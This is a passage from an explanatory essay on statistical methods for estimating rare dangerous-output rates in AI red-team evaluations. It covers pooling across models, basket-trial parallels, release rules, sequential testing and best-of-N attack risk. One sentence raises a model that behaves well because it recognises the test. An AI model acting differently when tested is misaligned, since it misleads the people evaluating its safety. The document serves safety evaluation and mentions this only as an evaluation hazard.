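| 0 | 0.92 | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 0.81 | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 11.7% | 14.6% |
| 6 | 0.20 | 21.7% | 29.8% |
| 8 | 0.07 | 28.3% | 40.0% |

For a model with a true rate of 40%, limiting the shrinkage raises the average estimate from 28.3% with full pooling to 39.7%. The typical error falls from 13.8 percentage points to 10.8, slightly below the 11.0 points from using the model's own observed rate alone.

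The high weight after a clean run needs careful interpretation, because it reflects only that clean runs are much more common in the pool than under the flat alternative. A clean run from a model that behaves well because it recognises the test would also increase the weight on that model belonging to the pool.

### How the alternative drives the result

A flat distribution sounds neutral, but its mean is 50%. That is why the estimate for a model outside the pool, 31.8%, is higher than the 30% the tester observed. Two other alternatives, again with equal starting weights, give different answers:

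| Alternative | Weight on the pool, 6 of 20 | Estimate, 6 of 20 | Weight on the pool, 0 of 20 | Estimate, 0 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 0.20 | 29.8% | 0.92 | 1.9% |
| Beta(1, 4), mean 20% | 0.15 | 27.0% | 0.77 | 2.2% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1), mostly near 0% or 100% | 0.53 | 25.7% | 0.61 | 1.2% |

The last alternative makes a rate near 30% so improbable that the pool explains 6 of 20 better, so more than half the weight stays on the pool. It might still appeal to a tester who wants to assume as little as possible, because it adds the equivalent of only 0.2 trials to the record. But an alternative meant to catch dangerous outliers has to give reasonable probability to the rates they are likely to have.

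The estimate also depends on the starting weights. *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* (Best, Price and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar mixture to borrow from one group of patients when judging a drug in another. It describes a tipping-point analysis, which finds how much prior weight the borrowed data would need for the drug to be judged effective. A red-team tester can run the same analysis on the starting weight given to the pool. With 6 successes in 20 trials and the flat alternative, the estimate drops below 25% only if that weight is at least 0.89. A developer who wants the lower figure then has to argue that the model almost certainly belongs with its predecessors, which is more useful than arguing about whether 0.5 is a fair default.

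If the pool was sound, the mixture with equal weights and the flat alternative loses about three quarters of the gain from pooling. Its typical error is 4.4 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for full pooling and 4.6 for the model's own rate. Most of the loss comes from ordinary members of the pool that had high counts by chance, such as 4 to 8 successes in 20 trials. Raising the starting weight on the pool to 0.9 cuts the loss to about 18% of the gain, but it also lowers the estimate for 6 of 20 to 24.8%. A one-sided cap of 0.68 standard errors would lose only about 6% of the gain in this pool, but it would leave the estimate for 8 of 20 at 32.7% instead of 40.0%.

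### Testing before pooling

Many testers would think first of using a significance test to compare the new model with the pool. They would combine the data if the difference isn't significant, and otherwise use only the new model's trials.

Zhang, Ham and Jasin (2026), in *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation*, study this rule for companies that want to use old experiments, such as tests of website changes, to estimate the effect of a new one. They start with the ideal case, in which the analyst knows the gap ε between the new true value and the old one. If V is the variance of the new estimate and V′ the variance of the old one, the best weight on the old data is

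V / (ε² + V + V′)

and using it always reduces the expected squared error, however large the gap. The credibility formula has the same form. It replaces ε² with VHM, the average squared gap over the models in the pool, and ignores V′. The trouble is that the tester doesn't know the gap for this particular model, and the only direct evidence about it is the same 20 trials that were too few to begin with.

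Their test compares the observed difference with its own uncertainty. The analyst pools if

|own average − pooled average| ≤ t × √(V + V′)

where t is the usual critical value, about 2 for a 5% test. The threshold therefore widens as the new data get noisier. With few trials, a large difference can pass, and the less a tester knows about a model, the more easily it joins the pool.

In the invented pool example, a new model with 5 successes in 20 trials has a success rate of 25%, with an estimated standard error of 9.9 percentage points. With the pool's small error added, the threshold is 20.9 points. The observed difference of 25% − 6% = 19 points is below that, so the tester pools. This rule weights every trial equally, so the new model's estimate falls from 25% to (5 + 48)/820 = 6.5%, half a point above the pool's average.

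A new model with a true rate of 20% would pass this test about 79% of the time with 20 trials, but less than 3% of the time with 100. The opposite problem occurs when a run has no dangerous outputs. The estimated variance is then zero, so the threshold is tiny, the test rejects the pool and the estimate returns to 0%. Zhang and colleagues assume that averages are roughly normally distributed and used 100 new observations in their simulations, so these failures come from applying the test to small counts of rare events.

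Even with normal data, the test is costly. Their formula for the case of many old experiments gives the following expected squared errors for a 5% test, as a multiple of the error from the new data alone:

| True gap, in standard errors | Always pool | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.44 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 25 | 1.02 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that the test always has a higher error than the better of always pooling and never pooling. It does worst when the gap is around two standard errors, which is large enough for pooling to do harm but small enough to pass the test about half the time. In the invented pool, a typical gap is about half a standard error, and testing first would lose about two fifths of the gain from plain pooling, even though nothing is wrong with the pool.

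They suggest a 10% test for more protection, since a larger significance level makes pooling less likely. That lowers the error at a gap of two standard errors from 2.44 to 1.95, but raises it from 0.28 to 0.44 when there is no gap. In their simulations, the test kept the error close to that of the new data alone when the average gap was large. But they simulated average gaps of about 0.2 and 6 standard errors, so they missed the range where the test does worst.

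### What cancer trials found when one group differed

These remedies have been used most heavily in cancer research. A basket trial gives one drug to patients who share a genetic mutation but have different cancers, and each type of cancer forms a group, or basket. The groups are small because the mutations are rare. Researchers count how many patients respond and decide for each group whether the drug works. The drug may work in some groups and not in others. For example, *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020) notes that response rates to one drug combination in the MyPathway study differed greatly between tumour types with the same genetic change.

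In *Borrowing Information Across Subgroups in Phase II Trials*, Freidlin and Korn (2013) used simulation to test the obvious approach, a hierarchical model. They concluded that it didn't work well, because the outcomes seemed to contain too little information to determine whether pooling was appropriate. They thought simple pooling might be useful where researchers have a strong reason to expect similar responses.

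Chu and Yuan (2018), in *A Bayesian basket trial design using a calibrated Bayesian hierarchical model*, found a similar result and attributed it to the small number of groups, which is also why VHM is hard to estimate from four models. They simulated trials with four groups of up to 30 patients. A response rate of 20% meant that the drug didn't work, and 35% was the target. They set every method's threshold so that each group would have a 10% chance of a false positive if the drug worked in none of them. Their calibrated method uses a formula tuned in advance to set the spread from a measure of how much the observed rates differ, so it resembles a gradual version of testing before pooling.

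| True response rates | Chance of declaring that the drug works in | Separate analysis | Hierarchical model | Calibrated method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% in all four | any one group | 72% | 97% | 81% |
| 45% in three, 20% in one | the 20% group | 10% | 55% | 12% |
| 20% in three, 35% in one | the 35% group | 72% | 57% | 69% |
| 15% in three, 35% in one | the 35% group | 72% | 41% | 67% |

When all the groups respond, the hierarchical model is far better than separate analysis. When one group doesn't, using the model leads to wrongly approving the drug for that group 55% of the time, and changing the prior on the spread between groups lowered this only to 49%. Chu and Yuan compared the model's estimates of the spread when all four groups responded at 35% and when two responded at 45% and two at 20%. The two distributions were essentially identical, so the estimates didn't reflect the difference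 between groups in the second case.

Berry Consultants, which designs trials with hierarchical models, argues for them on the grounds that treating each group separately exaggerates the differences between groups. If four groups of 20 patients have true response rates of 19%, 21%, 24% and 26%, the highest observed rate will average 32.8%. The firm acknowledges that the models perform poorly in what it calls "nugget" situations, where one group differs from all the rest, and treats this as a risk to balance when designing the trial. It also argues that shrinkage essentially disappears when the true effects range widely. Chu and Yuan's results are good evidence against relying on this when there are only four groups.

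Still, pooling can perform better on average. Daniells and colleagues simulated trials with five groups of 13 patients, drawing new true response rates for each trial instead of choosing difficult cases. The hierarchical model reached the right conclusion in all five groups in 63.1% of trials, compared with 57.6% for separate analysis. It had higher power (87.5% compared with 81.5%) but also a higher false-positive rate (5.0% compared with 2.3%). EXNEX was right in all five groups slightly more often than the hierarchical model, in 63.6% of trials, and had a false-positive rate of 3.2%.

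EXNEX also did better in the difficult cases. When four groups responded and one didn't, its false-positive rate was 16.1%, while the hierarchical model's rate reached 42.1% in trials with a mix of responsive and unresponsive groups. With group sizes from a real trial (7 to 20 patients), EXNEX's false-positive rate rose to 27.6% in a case with one unresponsive group. EXNEX also lost much of the benefit of pooling, since its power when every group responded was 92.2%, compared with 88.0% for separate analysis.

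That real trial, VE-BASKET, tested the drug vemurafenib. None of the 10 colorectal cancer patients responded, while 8 of 20 lung cancer patients did. Daniells and colleagues gave each group a prior probability of 0.5 of being exchangeable with the others. The data lowered that probability to 0.36 for the lung cancer group but left it at 0.50 for the colorectal group, the highest of the five. The data gave the mixture almost no information about which groups belonged together. Even so, its estimate of the colorectal response rate was 5.9%, compared with 9.7% from the ordinary hierarchical model.

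Their own modification first excludes any group whose observed rate isn't close to that of at least one other group. The strictest version requires the two rates to be identical. It kept the false-positive rate between about 10% and 11% when groups were the same size, but when sizes differ, identical rates are often impossible and the method hardly pools at all. Excluding groups before pooling is common in this field. *Basket trials in oncology*, a review of such methods, found that 9 of 41 stop partway through the trial to drop the cancer types that seem unresponsive, then pool the rest.

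### How far the parallel carries

Basket trials, like red teaming, have yes/no outcomes, short records and few groups. Estimating the spread from a handful of groups is the same problem in both, because it doesn't depend on what the groups are.

In red teaming, though, the more serious error is the opposite one. A "success" in a cancer trial is good news, and researchers worry most about approving a drug for a group it doesn't help. In red teaming a success is a dangerous output, so the equivalent false positive is a safe model that looks dangerous because the rest of the pool is. Safety testers worry most about missing one dangerous model among safe ones. That corresponds to the last two rows of Chu and Yuan's table, where pooling lowered the chance of detecting the single differing group from 72% to 57% or 41%. Those figures are more relevant here than the much-quoted 55% false-positive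 rate.

Red-team rates are also usually much lower than response rates. With 30 patients, a group with a 35% response rate has 10.5 responses on average, and a group at 20% has 6. With 20 trials, a model with a 9% dangerous-output rate produces 1.8 dangerous outputs on average, and a model at 2% produces 0.4. Those counts are even weaker evidence of whether the new model belongs to the pool, so a method that detected a different group poorly in a basket trial will probably do worse here. Repeated tries at the same prompts would weaken the evidence further, whereas patients are usually independent.

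The reasons for pooling are also weaker for AI models than for the groups in a basket trial. Those groups get the same drug for the same mutation, so researchers have some biological reason to expect similar responses before they see any data. The nearest equivalent for AI would be two models with the same safety training and the same filters. Developers also retrain their models between versions, while tumours don't change in response to earlier trial results.

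## Using a pooled rate in a safety decision

Even if a tester limits the shrinkage carefully, the estimate alone doesn't settle whether a developer should release the model. That also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Holding back a safe model means losing some months of revenue and use, while releasing a dangerous one could do far more harm. The credibility weight doesn't reflect this difference because it is based on squared error, which treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size alike.

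*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a loss with an adjustable penalty for underestimates. It can be set to equal squared error, or to penalize a tenfold underestimate almost five times as much as a tenfold overestimate. A small added constant keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, as a model's unpooled rate is after a run with no dangerous outputs. Parulekar and Liu used the loss to compare methods for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in small language models. Their own method often did best when the penalties were roughly symmetric, but a rival that tended to overestimate could beat it when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. The best estimator, and likewise the best amount of shrinkage, therefore depends on how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate.

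### A release rule with unequal costs

Suppose a developer has promised that its model's dangerous-output rate will be below 5%. Let L be the cost of releasing a model that breaks the promise, divided by the cost of holding back one that keeps it. Let P be the probability, given all the evidence, that the rate is above 5%. Releasing the model has an expected cost of L × P, and holding it back has an expected cost of 1 − P. The developer should release it if

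L × P < 1 − P, which means P < 1/(1 + L)

If L is 20, P has to be below 1/21, or 4.8%. The pooled estimate appears nowhere in this rule.

Statisticians who map diseases call P an exceedance probability. *Multi-Scale Multivariate Models for Small Area Health Survey Data*, which maps conditions such as diabetes in Chile, computes it by drawing many plausible rates from the fitted model and calculating the share above the threshold. A Beta distribution requires no simulation. The table uses the lopsided Beta(0.5, 9.5) pool, which has a mean rate of 5%, and three possible records for a new model.

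| Record | Pooled estimate | Chance that the rate is above 5% | Highest L at which to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 1.7% | 8.3% | 11 |
| 1 of 80 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 35 |
| 4 of 260 | 1.7% | 0.1% | about 840 |

The three estimates are identical and far below 5%. But with L at 20, the developer should hold back the model with the clean run and release the other two, because after 20 trials the chance of a high rate is still too large.

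The mean of the plausible rates is enough for a developer's decision if every dangerous output does the same amount of harm and the harms add up, because the expected harm is then proportional to the rate. This might be a suitable approach for minor harms such as abusive language. The developer needs more than the mean when promising to stay under a limit, or when a harm is so large that the first occurrence matters much more than the tenth.

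Using the shrunken estimate to flag dangerous models would also miss many of them. In *Interpreting Posterior Relative Risk Estimates in Disease-Mapping Studies*, Richardson, Thomson and colleagues (2004) simulated disease maps in which some areas had a raised risk. The shrunken estimates rarely raised a false alarm, even with very sparse data, but they often missed areas where the risk was less than double the normal level or where the expected number of cases was about 50 or less. A red-team tester with 20 trials and a pooled rate of 6% expects only 1.2 successes, far below 50.

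### What pooling does to the upper bound

A tester who has to report one number can choose it to fit the costs. If each point of underestimation costs 19 times as much as each point of overestimation, the best choice is the 95th percentile of the plausible rates, because 19/20 is 95%. After a clean run of 20 in the Beta(0.5, 9.5) pool, that is 6.4%, less than half the 13.9% bound from the model's own trials. The new model's record is the same in both cases, so the other models supply all of this gain. (The two bounds are different in kind, but that hardly matters here. A Bayesian who started with every rate equally plausible would get 13.3%.)

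| Successes in 20 trials | 95% bound, own trials only | 95% bound with the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 21.6% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 34.4% | 22.4% |

The bound depends on the pool. The four older models in the invented example have a mean rate of 6%. With a Beta distribution that has this mean and a K of 78, a clean run of 20 gives a bound of 8.7%. The chance that the rate is above 5% is then 40%, compared with 8% for the lopsided pool, even though the two pools have similar means. Half the models in the lopsided pool have rates below 2.4%, so a clean run suggests that the new model's rate is also that low. In the invented pool, nearly every model has a rate of several percent, and 20 clean trials do little to change the expectation that the new model does too.

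The pooled bound is right 95% of the time on average over models drawn from the pool. For a model with a particular rate, it can be right much less often:

| True rate | Chance that the pooled 95% bound is above it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 100% |
| 7% | 77% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 20% | 79% |
| 40% | 58% |

The figures go up and down because the number of successes has to be a whole number. The bound from the model's own trials is above the true rate at least 95% of the time in every row. The pooled bound never fails at true rates below 6.4%, where most of the pool's models are, so its average is good even though it does poorly for the most dangerous models. The same is true of the accuracy of the estimate itself.

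### Intervals that hold for pools of any shape

The bounds above also assume that the true rates follow a Beta distribution. Empirical Bayes intervals usually rely on a similar assumption, that the units' true values are normally distributed. They use the data on all the units to estimate that distribution, much as credibility theory does with VHM. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) shows that when the true values aren't normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval may contain the true value for as few as 74% of units.

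The robust interval has the same centre but is wider. It is wide enough to contain at least 95% of the true values for any distribution of those values with the estimated variance. The main version also uses the distribution's fourth moment, which reflects how heavy its tails are, and so gives a narrower interval.

The usual interval becomes less reliable as shrinkage gets heavier. As a rule of thumb, Armstrong and colleagues say that its coverage falls short by less than five percentage points if a unit's own data have a weight of at least 0.3. In the invented pool, 20 trials have a weight of 0.20, and at that weight their formula allows coverage as low as 88%. A robust interval that uses only the variance would be about 65% wider than the usual one, but still about a quarter narrower than an interval from the model's own data alone.

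But the robust interval, too, has the promised coverage only on average over units. It fails most often for units that differ most from the prediction, which are roughly the units whose estimates shrinkage makes worse. Armstrong and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off for someone who already cares more about the group than about any one member. They also cite a 1961 result by Pratt, which implies that 95% intervals with guaranteed coverage for every unit can be at most 15% shorter on average than the ordinary ones. A tester who needs that guarantee for one model can therefore gain little from pooling.

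These intervals also need many more units than a red-team tester has. The theory applies to large numbers of units, the simulations used 100 to 500, and the main application covered 595 areas of the United States. In that application, the robust 90% intervals were 75% to 88% shorter than the unpooled ones. With four models, the variance of the true rates is too uncertain for the coverage guarantee to be of much use.

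### How much a clean run shifts the odds

Rare outputs make all of this harder, because a clean run is then likely whether or not the model is dangerous. Kaur measures the evidence by comparing two hypotheses, an elevated rate p and an acceptable rate half as high. After n clean trials, the odds that the rate is the elevated one are multiplied by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

With an elevated rate of 1%, 20 clean trials multiply the odds by 0.90, which is barely any evidence. Dividing them by ten takes 458 clean trials. The number needed grows in proportion as the rate falls:

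| Elevated rate | Clean trials to halve the odds | To divide them by 10 | To divide them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

If testers can run at most 100,000 trials, they cannot even halve the odds when the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for outputs this rare, testers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

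The evidence a developer needs depends on the losses at stake and on the odds before testing. By Kaur's rule, a clean run must multiply the odds by at most 1/(L × prior odds). If L is 100 and the two hypotheses are equally likely before testing, the odds must fall by a factor of 100, which takes 915 trials at an elevated rate of 1%. A pool can lower the prior odds. If similar models have the elevated rate only one time in ten, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and 478 clean trials are enough. The pool replaces 437 trials on the new model, which is justified only if the new model resembles the others.

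A single success can be stronger evidence than a long clean run. With 520 trials and an elevated rate of 0.1%, a clean run multiplies the odds that the rate is elevated by 0.77, while one success multiplies them by 1.54. If the elevated rate is 1%, the clean run is the stronger evidence.

Better attacks can also replace large numbers of trials. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-team campaign would break 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, about as much as they would after 4,400 clean prompts at an elevated rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign would break 85% of acceptable models as well as 90% of dangerous ones, five failed campaigns would lower the odds less than one failure of the first kind. To measure the 90%, testers need a model they already know to be dangerous. Kaur writes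 that developers often build such models but almost never report the result.

### Concluding that a capability is absent

Some developers want to claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, which is a stronger claim than a shift in the odds. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this as a one-sided test, where claiming absence requires rejecting the hypothesis that the model succeeds at or above some threshold rate. They applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited claims of absence rested on too few trials for the thresholds that the accompanying policies implied.

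For a run of trials with no dangerous outputs, the p-value in *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) is the probability of such a run if the true rate equals the threshold. The upper bound comes from the same calculation. With a threshold of 5%, the p-value is 36% after 20 clean trials and falls below 5% after 59. A developer who makes ten claims at once that a rate is below the threshold must allow for ten chances to be wrong. Under the Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive, each claim needs a p-value of at most 0.5%, which takes 104 clean trials.

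Requiring no successes in 59 trials can also fail safe models. A model with a true rate of 1% would have at least one success about 45% of the time. Testers can allow one or two successes if they run more trials.

If ten models each have 100 clean trials and all share the same rate, the combined 1,000 trials give that rate a 95% upper bound of 0.3%. But if their rates can differ, the combined trials limit only the average of the ten rates. One model could have a rate of 2.9% and the other nine a rate of zero, and all ten would still be clean slightly more than 5% of the time. The 95% upper bound for each model therefore stays at 2.95%, the figure from its own 100 trials.

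The results from these ten models would be even less useful for judging an eleventh. Even if 10,000 clean trials on each had shown that none of the ten is dangerous, the upper bound on the share of dangerous models would still be 26%, because only ten models were sampled.

### When a few prompts carry most of the risk

If a million users each send one query, and the queries resemble the test prompts, the mean rate is enough to predict how many dangerous outputs they will get. It is much less useful for judging how likely a small test is to find the problem, or how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed.

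Suppose two models both have a mean rate of 0.1%. On the first, every prompt has a 0.1% chance of success. On the second, one prompt in 1,000 always succeeds and the rest never do. A test with 20 prompts and 50 tries at each would find nothing on the first model 37% of the time and nothing on the second 98% of the time. The second model would seem safer, but once somebody finds and shares a prompt that works, everyone who uses it will succeed.

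In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled response to it shows the behaviour, rather than recording only whether the query succeeded. This probability can be measured even when it is tiny and no response in the test was dangerous. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the number of queries, so they fit a curve to the ten highest values in a small test and extend it to a larger deployment.

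Suppose the top 1% of queries in a test have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities have exponents of −6 and −4. Under the scaling law, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, here a third, so the next two exponents are −2.67 and −1.78. In a deployment with 100,000 queries, the most dangerous one would have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%, even though every query in the test looked almost perfectly safe.

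Jones and colleagues used 900 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is useful accuracy for a hundredfold extrapolation, but not precise enough to decide a close case. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten queries happen to be the worst in the test. They assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, and the study covered only attackers who don't adapt.

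Repeated attempts at the same request raise a similar problem. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the success rates of different requests follow a Beta(α, β) distribution. For large N, the average chance of at least one success in N tries is then approximately

1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

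where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The parameter α controls how quickly the risk grows. If it is small, many requests almost never succeed, and further tries add little. The next table compares an invented model A, with a Beta(0.1, 4.9) distribution, and an invented model B, with a Beta(1, 99) distribution.

| Model | 1 try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 27% | 42% |
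| B | 1% | 50% | 91% |

A's single-try rate is twice B's, but an attacker who can try 100 times will do much better against B. Feng and colleagues observed such a reversal between two attack methods on one model, where the method that was behind after one try was ahead after 15. They used 100 tries per request to predict success rates after 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler prediction method.

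Credibility weighting can't correct for this, because VHM measures differences between models, not between prompts. A tester worried about persistent attackers should pool rates for the number of tries those attackers would make. That requires either more data or a forecast like these for every model in the pool.

### What to report

A reader can't judge a pooled estimate without seeing how much of it came from the new model. Kaur's proposed reporting template for clean runs includes the exact counts, the unit of a trial and the correlation between tries. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. For Claude 2, for example, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed reference. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and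 the report didn't give the number of bad responses among the 1,640, so the rate per response, which matters most to users, is unknown.

A pooled estimate needs a few more entries. Here they are for the invented example, assuming that the older models with rates of 2% and 5% form one family and those with 8% and 9% another:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Trial | One try at each of 20 prompts, same judge for all models |
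| New model's count | 0 of 20 |
| 95% bound from its own trials | 13.9% |
| Pool members | Four older models, with 4, 10, 16 and 18 successes in 200 trials each |
| Pooled rate | 6% |
| K, and weight of the new model's trials | 78 trials, 0.20 |
| Pooled estimate | 4.8% |
| Pooled 95% bound | 8.7% |
| Chance that the rate is above 5% | 40% |
| Estimate without the 2% and 5% family | 8.5% |
| Estimate without the 8% and 9% family | 3.0% |

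The last two rows use the same record for the new model but different pools. Without the safer family, the two remaining models are so alike that the estimate of VHM is negative, and the new model's estimate is their average. A developer who quoted only the 4.8% would hide how much it depends on the choice of pool. If the tester used a mixture to limit the shrinkage, the report should also give the starting and final weights on the pool.

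When a test has several tries per prompt, Kaur advises against putting the effective number of trials into the exact bound formula, which assumes a whole number of independent trials. It is better to report the ordinary bound together with one from a model that directly includes the correlation between tries on the same prompt.

### When to buy more trials

More trials are worth running only if they could change the decision, and the losses determine how much they are worth. In the Beta(0.5, 9.5) pool with L at 20, a developer with 20 clean trials should hold the model back. The rate has a 92% chance of being below 5%, so the expected loss from holding the model back is 0.92, counting the loss from holding back a safe model as 1.

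If ten more trials were all clean, the probability that the dangerous-output rate exceeds 5% would fall to 4.5%, just low enough to release the model. But the decision would still be so close that running those ten trials lowers the expected loss only to 0.87. Running 60 more lowers it to 0.29, because the results would usually be clear either way. The 60 trials are therefore worth running if they cost less than about 0.6 on the same scale, but a small batch is hardly worth running.

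Without the pool, a developer who started by treating every rate as equally plausible would need 59 clean trials to release the model instead of 30. With 30 to 58 clean trials, the release decision therefore depends on the pool. In that range, the tester should run more trials if the budget allows, especially if the pool has failed any of the checks on exchangeability. A model with a true rate of 6% would produce no dangerous outputs in 30 trials 16% of the time.

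Checking the results during testing also raises the chance of at least one false positive, to about 14% if a tester checks five times and applies an ordinary 5% test each time. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) recommends testing in batches with a stricter standard at each check, using a method that Pocock published in 1977. With five checks, the significance threshold at each check is about 1.6%. This slightly reduces statistical power but allows the tester to stop early.

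Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a different method, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which checks after every trial how much more probable the results are at an acceptable rate than at an unacceptable one. For rates of 1% and 5%, each failed attack multiplies this ratio by 0.99/0.95, or 1.042, and each successful attack multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. Suppose the tester accepts a 5% chance of passing a model at the 5% rate and a 10% chance of failing one at the 1% rate. The formula in *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* then requires 71 trials without a successful attack to pass the model. One successful attack adds about 39 trials, and two in the first 25 trials fail the model.

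A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need 153 trials. For a model with a true rate of 1%, the sequential test would end after about 96 trials on average, 37% fewer. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent.

Real red teaming rarely follows a plan this exactly, because money runs out or someone thinks of a better attack. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) therefore uses e-values, which control the false-positive rate however the auditor chooses cases and whenever the audit stops. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical methods, explains an e-value as the winnings from betting against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that the rate is at least 5%. Starting with a stake of 1, the tester can use Wald's ratio as the winnings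 and pass the model once they reach 20. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. Reaching it takes 73 clean trials, 14 more than a single test at a fixed point.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* describes the idea that Bayesian calculations are immune to this problem as folklore that holds only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses. A tester whose prior comes from a doubtful pool has little reason to think it safe to watch the exceedance probability and stop when it is low enough.

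A safer way to use the pool is to base the tester's bet on it. If similar models usually have rates near 0.1%, the tester can bet on 0.1% instead of 1%, and 60 clean trials are then enough. With that bet, each dangerous output sets the tester back by about 78 trials instead of 39, so the test may take much longer if the pool is misleading. But the chance of passing a model with a rate of 5% or more is still at most one in 20, whatever the other models' rates were.

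A rule that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough can stop too early for a release decision. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes AISI software that ends an evaluation once the interval around a hierarchical model's estimate is narrow enough. In nine validation runs of about 2,000 planned trials each, it would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97% with almost the same scores. But if release requires a rate below 5%, an interval from 3% to 7% meets a five-point width limit without showing whether the rate is low enough.

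A clean run also produces a narrow interval quickly, before a rare success has had much chance to appear. Pilditch therefore treats the interval as five times as wide when the estimated rate is below 1%. None of the nine runs triggered that safeguard, although Pilditch tested it separately. The software's model also can't assign any prompt a success rate below about 0.25%, and its intervals can be too narrow when rates are close to zero. The method is a sensible way to save trials on common outputs so that the tester can use them on rare ones.
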